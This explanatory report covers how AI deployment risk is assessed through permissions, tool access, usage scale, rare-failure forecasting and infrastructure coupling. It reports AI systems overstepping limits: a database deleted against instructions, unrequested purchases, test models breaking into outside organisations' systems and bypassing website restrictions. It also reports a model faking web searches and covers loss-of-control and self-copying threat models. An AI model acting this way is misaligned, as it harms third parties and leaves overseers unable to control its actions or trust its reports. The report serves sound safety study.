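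Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe two real cases in which an AI system acted against its instructions or training. One system deleted an entire database although it had been instructed not to modify the code. OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask before making purchases. An assessor should therefore record what each permission allows and what enforces it.

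An agent that can persuade a user to grant more access is even harder to assess. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a very capable system whose only channel to the outside world is a terminal where researchers talk to it. Its contextual capabilities are small, but its reachable capabilities are large if it can talk the researchers into giving it internet access. In that case, its affordances depend on its skill at persuasion.

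An agent can gain more access simply by asking its user for it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped work on its own, it was asking for missing credentials, tokens or other access in 12% of cases. These requests are usually reasonable, and a user who wants the job finished has good reason to agree.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, uses "affordance" and "capability" differently. It treats a system's components and design as affordances, and running code or altering an agent's permissions as capabilities. If someone takes away an agent's tool, the agent loses a capability under this usage, but only an affordance under Sharkey and colleagues' usage. A statement that an agent "has the capability to run code" may therefore describe the model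 or the deployment, depending on who wrote it.

### Auditing changes in access

Sharkey and colleagues trace an AI system's effects on the world back through their causes. The effects come from the system's behaviour, which depends on its affordances, absolute capabilities and propensities. The capabilities and propensities depend on the network's internal structure, which comes from learning. Learning depends on computing power and training data. People influence the whole chain through decisions about security, deployment, training and governance. The framework covers these causes with five kinds of audit: evaluations of the system itself, and audits of security, deployment, training design and governance.

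Because affordances are a separate cause of behaviour in this scheme, a developer can make a system more dangerous without changing the model. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend an audit, including a risk assessment and new evaluations, whenever someone proposes to change a system's affordances. Giving the hospital's chat assistant write access to patient records, for example, would call for an audit. They also recommend releasing a system in stages, so that evaluators can study it before it has many affordances.

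They define affordances broadly to include tools, interfaces, guardrails, training on live interactions and the number of users. The number of users affects risk for different reasons than the number of tools does, so measuring it separately is clearer.

Capabilities and affordances can vary independently in this framework, but Sharkey and colleagues expect them to become linked in very capable systems. Thieves have more reason to steal such a system, and they could run it with any tools they liked. The system may also be better at copying itself out of its developer's control. The developer could then no longer rely on limiting the system's access to offset its high capability.

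The recommendation to audit every change suits a developer who adds a tool to its own product. It is harder to apply when users connect tools themselves, as many now do, because the developer may not know that anything has changed.

### Apollo Research's framework

Stix and colleagues also work from affordances in Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (November 2025). The playbook is about loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Apollo Research, where Sharkey and colleagues also wrote their framework, studies whether AI models deceive people or evade safety tests.

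Stix and colleagues concentrate on factors outside the model because they think policymakers could not yet use a framework based on capabilities and propensities, although they think such a framework would be ideal. Researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control, what skills make up each one, and at what level they become dangerous. Companies also measure dangerous capabilities differently. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while a comparable threshold at Google DeepMind concerned how much a model had accelerated AI progress. Researchers also have no agreed way to assess several capabilities in combination.

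The framework from Stix and colleagues covers deployment context, affordances and permissions. Deployment context combines the environment a system works in with what it is used for. An AI system that only scans and transliterates old documents for an army is not in a high-stakes context, but one that works in a targeting system is, even though both are in a military environment. Critical infrastructure and AI research are also high-stakes contexts. The assessor decides whether the context is high-stakes and then checks whether a failure could spread to connected systems. Stix and colleagues would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the safeguards.

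For each affordance, the assessor asks whether the task needs it, lists the actions it would make possible and the harm they could do, and limits it through permissions, which should follow the principle of least privilege. The assessor also weighs the benefits of broader permissions against the loss of human oversight, and considers whether a future system could manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more permissions. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

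Suppose the hospital applies these steps to the agent that updates medication lists overnight. The agent needs a connection to the patient records but doesn't need its e-mail account or web browser, so the hospital removes those two. The records connection would let the agent delete allergies or change a diagnosis, so the hospital restricts it to the medication list. The hospital could also have the agent propose changes for a pharmacist to review. The pharmacist might then catch a mix-up between two patients before anyone gave the wrong drug, but every change would have to wait until morning.

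Stix and colleagues say they do not quantify risk or assess how likely particular scenarios are. Their framework can therefore help the hospital identify which changes would reduce risk, but not judge whether the reduction is worth the pharmacist's time.

They also say that it largely avoids the open questions about capability, which is only partly true. An assessor can list every action possible with a tool that edits one field, but for a browser or a tool that can run any code, the list depends on what the model is able to do with it. Whether a system could manipulate its users also depends on its capability.

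Stix and colleagues expect the framework to come under pressure in the longer term. Restrictions make a system less useful, so deployers have economic and strategic reasons to relax them, and more advanced systems may find ways around them. Apollo Research presents the framework as a complement to work on capabilities and proposes making it a standard part of AI risk assessment.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three similar factors that affect the risk of losing control: criticality, access and permissions. Its "access" means almost the same as "affordances" in the playbook. Criticality is the importance of the systems that the AI interacts with, which is only part of what Stix and colleagues mean by deployment context. For example, an agent that reads a power station's logs and one that operates its valves both interact with a critical system. Under the report's factors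 they differ mainly in their permissions, but in the playbook they also differ in their use, and so in their deployment context. An assessor who scored the factors from both schemes together could easily count this difference twice.

The report also warns that deployers may be reluctant to limit access and permissions when doing so is expensive or slow. Unnecessary permissions can therefore accumulate without anyone deciding that they are safe. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies methods from safety engineering to this problem and lists eight hazardous states of a system, meaning conditions that could lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. The first is that an AI system has technical permissions beyond what its task requires. On this view, excess permissions are a fault to correct even if the agent has never used them.

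### Deriving limits from a model's mistakes

Least privilege is difficult to apply when a task needs broad permissions. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes using a model's own mistakes to decide which permissions to restrict first. The method has three steps:

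1. A defence or intelligence agency tests the model on questions that resemble its intended work.
2. The agency takes the wrong answers and works out which affordances and permissions would let the model cause harm if it acted on them.
3. The agency restricts those affordances and permissions, while leaving the model able to carry out the correct action.

The paper demonstrates this with one question about derivative classification, the marking of new documents that draw on material already classified as secret. A model that gives such a document too low a marking does harm if it can also send the document to people without the right clearance. An agency could therefore let the model suggest markings and draft documents but require a person to release them.

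The method improves on a general checklist by connecting a deployment's permissions to evidence about the model that will use them, but that evidence has weaknesses. A wrong answer to a question may reflect missing knowledge, and it does not establish what an agent would do with real tools, an objection Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young raise against questionnaires in general. A model could also answer every question correctly and still misuse a permission that no question covered. The paper demonstrates the reasoning with one worked question but does not test whether the resulting limits prevent harm.

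### Measuring tools and permissions

Much of the evidence on what agents can reach comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools. A small program called an MCP server provides one or more tools that the agent can call, for example to search a database or send an e-mail.

Within one organisation, an assessor can start with configuration files. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, notes that these files show which agents and servers someone has installed, even when none are running. The detector the paper evaluates reads only the files in a user's profile, so it misses servers declared in a project's folder. An agent's permissions can also be broader than its list of tools suggests. According to MCP's documentation, a server on a user's computer runs with that user's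 account permissions, so a tool for renaming files may technically be able to delete anything the user can.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, measured tools across the public MCP ecosystem for the UK AI Security Institute. Stein argues that the model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, while the available tools determine whether that tendency leads to harmful actions. The study began with 73,338 possible servers from GitHub and the Smithery registry. Filtering left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

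The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or making a payment. Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's classification 81% of the time. Stein estimated use from monthly downloads, which were available for 3,854 servers.

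Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. They made up only 36% of published tools, so counting published tools would have underestimated how much agents' access was changing. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Software and other IT work accounted for 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads. Servers that could make payments were a small group but grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

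These figures describe the supply of tools better than their use. A download records an installation but does not show whether an agent ever called the tool, so Stein had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. The data also leave out private tools and many ready-made connections in chatbots. Stein suggests that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

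As general-purpose tools become more common, assessors can learn less from a list of a model's tools. An assessor who sees a tool for transferring cryptocurrency knows roughly what could go wrong. But a browser can download a necessary file or malware, and the assessor can't tell which from the tool's name. The assessor also has to know which accounts the browser is logged into and which sites it can open.

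Anthropic's study of agent autonomy examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single request by a model to use a tool, from customers who build on Anthropic's models. Claude rated every call for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10 and judged what safeguards were in place. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 calls in the sample, and Anthropic notes that a single error in a rare, high-risk action can matter a great deal.

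People appeared to have some part in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, but only 67% of calls for highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many, but a mistake in a long and complex task may also be harder to notice afterwards.

Claude Code users tend to give the agent broader permissions as they gain experience. By default, users must approve each action, but they can turn on automatic approval for everything. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That may work well for code, which a programmer can restore from an earlier version, but it would be a poor substitute for approval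 where an action cannot be undone, because the interruption would come too late.

The percentages are uncertain because Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand, for privacy reasons, and analysed calls one at a time, without seeing the rest of the customer's system. A human may have later reviewed some calls that seemed unsupervised, and some that seemed dangerous were probably tests.

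### Security tests that reached the real internet

A record of an agent's access can also be wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and said that a search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as severe.

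OpenAI's models had created their own way out, whereas Anthropic's used an internet connection that was already open. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the model had to find a hidden piece of information in an exercise built by an outside partner. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner knew. The models were running without the usual safeguards against misuse because the tests were meant to measure what they could do, and Anthropic had relied on the isolation of the test environment to make this safe.

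The models therefore had an affordance that nobody had meant to provide. Their permissions were also unclear, because the instructions did not say which systems were part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that its target was a real company, but still treated it as part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had the same name. Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* aptly describes this as mistaking ability for permission. When researchers reran parts of the record with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

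Clearer information had less effect on Claude Mythos 5, which released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real. When researchers edited the record to make this evidence plainer, the model still took harmful actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped after concluding that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns, so stopping in the original run may have been luck.

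In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By September, having learned more, it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued the task even when this could cause harm. It still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned.

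These conclusions are compatible, because the models could harm those organisations only if the connection was open, and whether they did so then depended on the model. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true.

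The original review cannot provide a better rate. Its three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but in two of them the model looked elsewhere after failing to reach its intended target. Most runs presumably involved no such failure, so the low count is weak evidence of what models would do when they couldn't reach their target.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. The model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Correcting the earlier misconfiguration would not have prevented this, and an accurate inventory would have listed the connection as intended. The testers would also have needed limits on what the model could do with the connection, or a model more inclined to respect such limits.

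In October, Anthropic disclosed further cases from its tests and internal use. Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) reported that some of the sites belonged to governments. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, which a company can do far more quickly than it can retrain a model. But Anthropic's evaluators can no longer observe how a model behaves on the real web, where many customers will use it.

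## How many people use a model and how often it runs

Access determines how much damage one run of a model can do. The total damage also depends on how many times the model runs. A failure too rare for a test to detect can still happen thousands of times once the model is widely used.

The scale of use can be measured by reach, the number of people who interact directly with a model in a given period, and by volume, the number of times it runs. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users make about 1.5 billion images a week, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with one of the company's product leads. Reach and volume are therefore similar for images, but they can be very different for agents. If one administrator's account runs the hospital agent that updates 3,000 medication lists a night, its reach is one person and its volume is 3,000 runs a night. Volume can also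 grow while reach stays the same. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people with individual plans use ChatGPT more often over time.

A run may be one reply, one conversation or one complete agent task. The choice matters because multiplying a failure rate per reply by the number of conversations gives the wrong total.

### The chance of at least one failure

Let p be the chance that a single run produces a certain harmful behaviour. The chance that the run does not produce it is 1 − p. If n runs are independent and all have the same p, the chance that none of them produces it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Therefore:

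P(at least one event in n runs) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The expected number of events is simply n × p. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million runs, the two quantities are:

| Runs | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | more than 99.99% |

If a model shows a behaviour about once in a million runs, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 0.1% chance of detecting it, while a deployment of 10 million runs would produce about ten instances.

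The last two columns are easy to confuse. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a model that gets a million queries a day and responds harmfully to one in a million. They approximate the chance of a harmful output each day as n × p, which is 1. This approximation works only when n × p is well below 1. The model would average one harmful output a day, but more than a third of days would have none.

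Both assumptions behind the formula can fail. Runs are not independent if a faulty software update makes the hospital agent misread every record until somebody notices. The expected number of wrong medication lists over a year may be the same as if the errors were scattered, because n × p does not require independence. But the hospital would have many nights without errors and one night with as many as 500, too many for a pharmacist who can correct one list a day to fix by morning.

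The value of p also varies between runs. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trickery, and estimated how often several small open models would comply. Rewording often changed the rate by orders of magnitude. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to one request about xenophobia roughly once in 8 million tries, but 28% of the time with the most effective rewording. An average p still gives the right expected total if the test queries are a fair sample of what users will ask. If they were chosen for convenience, a few phrasings missing from the test could account for most of the harm.

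### What a clean test can rule out

When a test finds no failures, a statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives an upper limit for the rate. The idea is to find the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p is about 3/n. A test of 1,000 runs with no events therefore rules out only rates above 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A rate of 0.3% would produce 30,000 events in 10 million runs, and although the true number may well be zero, the test cannot distinguish between the two.

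Larger tests lower the limit only slowly. An evaluator needs three million clean runs to bring it down to one in a million. Bringing it below one expected event in a deployment of 10 million runs would take 30 million clean runs, three times as many as the deployment itself.

The rule also assumes that whoever checks the runs catches every failure. If the checker catches half of them, the limit after 1,000 clean runs is 0.6%.

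### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A test that records only whether each response was harmful misses how likely each query was to elicit a harmful answer. Two queries may both get a refusal, although one would elicit a harmful answer once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic and elsewhere, use these differences to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test.

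They call the chance that a given query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest values, so they try to predict how high these values will be in a larger set of queries. The method has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the test.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
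3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate, for each, the share S of all queries that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, ln S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert this score back to a probability. The result is the forecast for the worst query among n.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which ln S falls in a straight line as the score rises.

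Each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest expected elicitation probability by a constant factor. For example, in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 might have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6 and one in 1,000 at least 10^−4, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If this pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will reach about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%. The worst query in the test would elicit the behavior about once in 10,000 tries, but a deployment of 100,000 queries should include one that elicits it about once in 60.

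The extended line yields forecasts of three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each query once:

Aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula without the assumption that every run has the same p.

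To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each one. They used measurements from a few hundred queries to forecast results for up to 90,000 queries (up to 500,000 for aggregate risk), then compared the forecasts with the actual results for the larger set. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. In most experiments the "behaviour" was one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, because they could calculate the chance of a fixed sentence from the model's internal probabilities without repeated sampling.

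Their method fits a line to the top ten scores. They compared it with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
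| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, so these forecasts are rough, though they were often better than the average suggests. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. The line underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates matter because they give a developer false confidence. Aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was especially dangerous, because many small probabilities added up.

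A smaller experiment resembled real misuse more closely. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each query and checked whether any contained a telltale keyword. The method correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

Jones and colleagues also tested their forecasts on ordinary, non-malicious use. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave a model various jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In the important cases, where no system prompt in the test had made the model prefer the misaligned answer, their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. The gain is modest, and they acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in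 open-ended use.

The method has more serious limits. A line through ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. The researchers simulated only deployments small enough to test directly, so they have not checked the extrapolation to billions of queries. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail.

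### Later tests of the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the forecast to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. From a small sample of these prompts, they predicted the highest probability, across a larger set, that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

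Jones and colleagues had more often found their forecasts too high, and Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis suggests why the results differ. Random noise in the top ten scores usually tilts the line so that the forecast is too high. But if the deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks, the forecast covers only the common kinds and is too low. Real users' prompts are more varied than those of Jones and colleagues, who generated all their queries for a substance from a single instruction and so probably had few rare kinds to miss.

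For example, one prompt in a hundred million might make a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. If the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones, a better forecasting formula cannot help predict how the model will respond to the rare ones.

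Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the error of forecasts made from the test. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A model trained on a risk score may also improve its score without becoming safer, so they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

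Angell and colleagues measured small probabilities using importance sampling, which needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. They alter a model's internal activity to make it more likely to give harmful answers, collect those answers, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer once in ten tries, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give it, that answer adds one in 10,000 to the estimate for the original. The technique requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator could not use it on most commercial models.

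*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten passes the first of six levels of severity, and one in ten of those that pass each level also passes the next, the chance of passing all six is one in a million, yet evaluators never have to find anything rarer than one in ten at any step. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often models write excessively long replies. But the prompts are artificial strings drawn from a mathematical distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. An assessor could use the results to compare models but should not multiply them by a number of users.

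### Checking predictions against real conversations

OpenAI has a more direct source of realistic queries in its record of past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

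The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model worked about as well overall. The simulation was more useful when a rate changed by at least half, beating that assumption for 8 of 11 kinds of misbehaviour.

The least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulation and the live product, and may be able to fix those differences.

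Simulated conversations can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Its chance of appearing is just under 10%. They had also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in about 0.003% or more of ChatGPT traffic, and their audit found none. A behaviour just below that threshold could still happen nearly 36,000 times a week if 1.2 billion people each had one conversation a week.

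### Counting a model's users

These calculations need a usage figure, which outsiders seldom have. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) worked out how a regulator could measure the reach of a general-purpose model. Reach matters legally because the EU's AI Act includes user numbers among its criteria for identifying models that pose systemic risk.

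Röttger and colleagues count only people who give the model an input and get a response. They exclude people who read an AI-written article or whose e-mail passes through an AI spam filter. They argue that including such people would mean counting every internet user for the major models, which would make the number useless for regulation. Their rule is a sensible way to tell widely used models from others, but it leaves out people who only receive automated decisions, such as the hospital's patients.

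The proposed metrics depend on how people access the model. For a website or app with accounts, the provider counts registered users who send more than N requests in a given period. If no account is needed, it counts internet (IP) addresses instead, which is less accurate because one person may use several. Software developers usually connect their programs to the model through an application programming interface (API), and the provider then counts accounts that make more than N requests. Röttger and colleagues suggest a period of one month and an N somewhat above 1, to exclude people who try a model once.

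A single API account can hide many users. A tutoring app with 500,000 pupils may send all their questions through one account, so the company that runs the API would count one user. The proposed remedy is for the app's owner to report its users too. But to spare small firms, only providers above a threshold, probably some thousands of users, would have to report. A thousand apps with 900 users each would therefore leave 900,000 people uncounted.

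The proposal can also count people twice. Someone may use the same model through two companies, or through both a website and an API. The tutoring app's API account would also count as a user, in addition to its 500,000 pupils. Röttger and colleagues expect the effect on the total to be negligible. This is plausible for API accounts, which are few compared with the people they serve. It is less clear for people who use one model through several products, and the study has no data on how many do.

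The study rejects the obvious measures that a regulator could collect without companies' cooperation. Downloads, "likes" on code-sharing sites, internet searches and news coverage indicate a model's popularity, but not how many people in the EU used it last month or when that number fell. Closed models have no public downloads, and anyone could inflate some of the other figures. Surveys are unsuitable because the AI Act regulates models, and people may know that they use ChatGPT but rarely know which version of which model answered them. A regulator would also have to survey a large sample across the EU every month or so.

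The remaining source is reports from providers, who probably already track most of these numbers. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports. They suggest collecting reports for several months before setting any threshold, because very little is publicly known about how many people use each model. They expect that only models with millions of users should count as high-reach.

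They are also cautious about whether a regulator should use reach at all. Doing so would bring popular but less capable models under the rules, which would burden more companies and could draw attention away from the most capable models. A focus on bias and discrimination could make the law more contentious in places where people see these as political issues rather than safety issues. The regulator would also need staff who understand social effects as well as technical security, which could strain its resources. They do not weigh these objections against the benefits.

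### Harms that grow with use and harms one user can cause

Röttger and colleagues focus mainly on harms that are slight in any one conversation. A model might argue against AI regulation whenever somebody asks about it, reinforce gender stereotypes in stories, or give misleading answers about climate change. If such a model changes the opinion of one user in 1,000, it changes ten opinions among 10,000 users and a million among a billion. One model's bias also pushes all its users in the same direction, whereas mistakes from many different sources may partly cancel out.

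For these harms, reach is close to the exposure term in a disaster formula. Wide reach also means a model can do large-scale damage without being highly capable. Röttger and colleagues think such harms are almost certainly happening already, though they are probably less severe than the worst misuse of a very capable model. They infer this from how widely people use the models and do not measure any change in opinion.

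Help with a biological weapon is different because one success may be enough. More users make it more likely that one of them wants such help, but the risk can be high even with few users if one determined person can keep asking. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. When Angell and colleagues took only the most likely answer from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. A company may therefore reduce this risk more by limiting how often each account can try, or by closing accounts that keep trying, than by limiting the number of users.

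The number of accidents agents cause depends mainly on how often they run. The hospital agent makes as many mistakes in 3,000 updates whether one administrator or fifty start them. Röttger and colleagues decided against counting API requests because one user can make many of them. That choice is right for measuring influence on public opinion, but the number of requests or completed tasks is better for predicting accidents.

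### Incident counts without a denominator

Lists of AI incidents usually don't include the number of runs in which incidents could have happened. If one assistant has 40 reported incidents in 400 million conversations and another has 10 in 5 million, the first has four times as many incidents, but the second has 20 times the rate (2 per million conversations, compared with 0.1). A reader who saw only the incident counts would wrongly conclude that the first assistant was more dangerous.

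Public counts of incidents are unreliable because a failure is included only if somebody notices it, recognises that AI was involved and reports it. Journalists are also more likely to write about a famous product, so wide use can raise both the number of failures and the share of them that people report.

Companies publish some usage figures. OpenAI (2026) announced in August that its products had more than one billion weekly users and more than two million business customers. By December the company said ChatGPT alone had over 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report of a Bloomberg story. If the number of failures per user stayed constant, this growth would raise the number of incidents by a third, and someone who saw only the incidents might conclude that the models had become less safe.

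Even these figures are poor denominators, because they count people rather than runs, cover the whole world, and describe products that contain several models. The total for ChatGPT does not show how many conversations GPT-5.4 had, so nobody outside OpenAI could have calculated the rate of 35.2 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000. Anthropic could give a rate for its cybersecurity incidents only because it had its own complete records.

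An organisation that deploys a model has such records of its own use. If the hospital finds four patient mix-ups in 90,000 updates, its rate is about 4.4 per 100,000. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 11 per 100,000. But the estimate comes from the hospital's own patients and permissions, which a developer's test could only approximate.

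## When critical systems depend on AI

An assessor has to consider criticality, dependence and coupling to find out what else stops working when a model fails, because a count of the model's failures does not show this. Criticality is how much harm follows if a function stops or goes wrong. Dependence is how much that function needs the model to continue. Coupling is how directly and quickly a failure in one system spreads to connected systems.

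Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review from Australia's science agency CSIRO, define critical infrastructure as systems whose disruption would significantly affect public safety, economic stability, national security or essential services. Their examples include energy, water, transport, health care and finance. Apollo Research's category of high-stakes contexts is likewise mostly a judgement about criticality. A model can work in a critical system and still be loosely coupled to it, or be tightly coupled to something that hardly matters:

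| Deployment | Criticality | Dependence | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that advises a power-grid operator | High | Low, while operators can work without it | Loose, because a person has to act on the advice |
| Model that automatically adds late fees to a gym's bills | Low | High, if nobody else calculates the fees | Tight, because each error goes straight onto a bill |
| Agent that updates a hospital's medication lists overnight | High | Depends on whether staff can still update the lists by hand | Tight, if nurses use the new lists in the morning |

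The coupling in the table is between the model and the system it serves. The grid itself is tightly coupled because supply has to match demand at every moment, so the effects of an operator's bad switching decision can spread quickly.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea of tight coupling after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) classifies technological systems by how tightly coupled they are and how complex their interactions are.

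Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes tight coupling and interactive complexity. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, steps must follow a fixed order, only one method will work, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay a step, change the order or find a substitute. Interactive complexity means that small failures can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators do not understand at the time. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is interactively complex because a fault in one stage can disturb a stage that seems unrelated.

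Complexity and tight coupling can occur separately. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can easily understand a failure but may be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

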